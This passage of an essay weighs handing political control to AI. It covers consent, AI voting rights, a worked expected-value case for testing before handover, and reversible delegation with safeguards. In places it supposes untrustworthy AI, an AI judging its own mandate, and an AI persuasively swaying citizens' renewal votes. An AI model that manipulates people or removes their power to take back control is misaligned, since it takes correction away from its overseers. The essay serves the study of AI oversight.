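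Even if people voted for a permanent handover, as supporters could say they might, the vote would not be enough to justify it. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity's consent comes in at present, and Williams says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. If a majority did approve it, children and later generations would still live under the arrangement without having agreed to it. They also live under constitutions they never voted for, but they can amend those. John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. A country that voted for a permanent handover would likewise be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting its vote.

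Bentham's Bulldog replies, in the essay for Forethought, that human rule may disenfranchise far more beings. If some AI systems have interests, a government that answers only to people excludes them. He regards giving AI systems basic political rights as one of the most promising ways to hand over power. The balance of power would then depend largely on the number of AI systems. In a country with 100 million adult citizens and a billion AI systems, one vote each would leave people with about 9 percent of the total. Someone could accept that AI systems' interests matter and still prefer to protect them by law rather than give AI systems a majority of the votes.

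### Decisions that nobody can undo

Opponents of handing control to an AI can also argue for waiting without settling whether it would rule well. People who wait can still hand over control later, but once they do, they may never be able to take it back.

The value of testing an AI before handing decisions over to it depends on how many untrustworthy systems the test catches. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI is trustworthy, and that handing over to it gains 100 if it is and loses 500 if it isn't. Handing over now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting ten years reduces the gain by a tenth but gives people time to test the AI. If the test catches every untrustworthy system, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If it catches half, waiting is worth 81 − 0.05 × 500 = 56. If it catches none, waiting is worth 81 − 0.1 × 500 = 31, which is less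 than handing over now.

In this example, waiting is better as long as the test catches more than 18 percent of bad systems, so delay is valuable only if people use it to learn something. That figure depends on the test never rejecting a good system and on people keeping control for the whole ten years, which Mowshowitz doubts. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because some people will die during those ten years of diseases that a better-run world would have cured. The case for waiting quickly gets stronger as the possible loss grows, for instance to extinction or permanent tyranny.

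### Delegation that people can take back

People could delegate decisions to AI for a limited time and on terms they chose, rather than keeping every decision or giving them up permanently. Democracies already delegate like this. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates, but the government sets the inflation target, and the Treasury can take the power back in extreme economic circumstances. Few people think this arrangement made British voters lose control of their country.

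The legal right to take a decision back may mean little in practice. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes trusting an AI that could harm people from letting it make decisions. One of his examples is a programmer who gives Claude a high-level goal and accepts whatever it suggests unless he can see within two seconds that it is insane. In another, a scenario set in 2028, an army of superintelligent AI systems must obey a human oversight committee that is formally in control, but the AI makes nearly all the most important decisions.

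Suppose parliament lets an AI decide assisted dying applications for three years. To end the arrangement, parliament needs evidence of how the AI has behaved that doesn't come only from the AI's own reports. Doctors could decide one application in ten without seeing the AI's answer, and the ministry could then compare their decisions with the AI's. Parliament also needs people who can take over the work. If the ministry once had forty trained assessors and now has two, it can't take the decisions back for years, even if the law allows it to. Working without the AI for a month each year would show whether the ministry can still do the job. Keeping forty assessors is expensive, and a finance minister will call it waste for as long as the AI performs well.

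People must also keep the authority to renew the AI's mandate. If the AI decides whether the conditions for ending that mandate have been met, parliament has given up the decision that let it take back the others it delegated.

With those protections, people who choose a delegation and can end it are still in charge even if they follow the AI's advice almost every time, just as a client is still in charge when she nearly always accepts her lawyer's advice. The hardest protection to secure is a free judgment at the end of the three years, because an AI that citizens consult every day can influence what they think of it. Suppose they would vote to renew with probability 0.95 if it had served them well, and 0.9 if it had served them badly but persuasively. A vote to renew would then barely change the odds that it had served them well.
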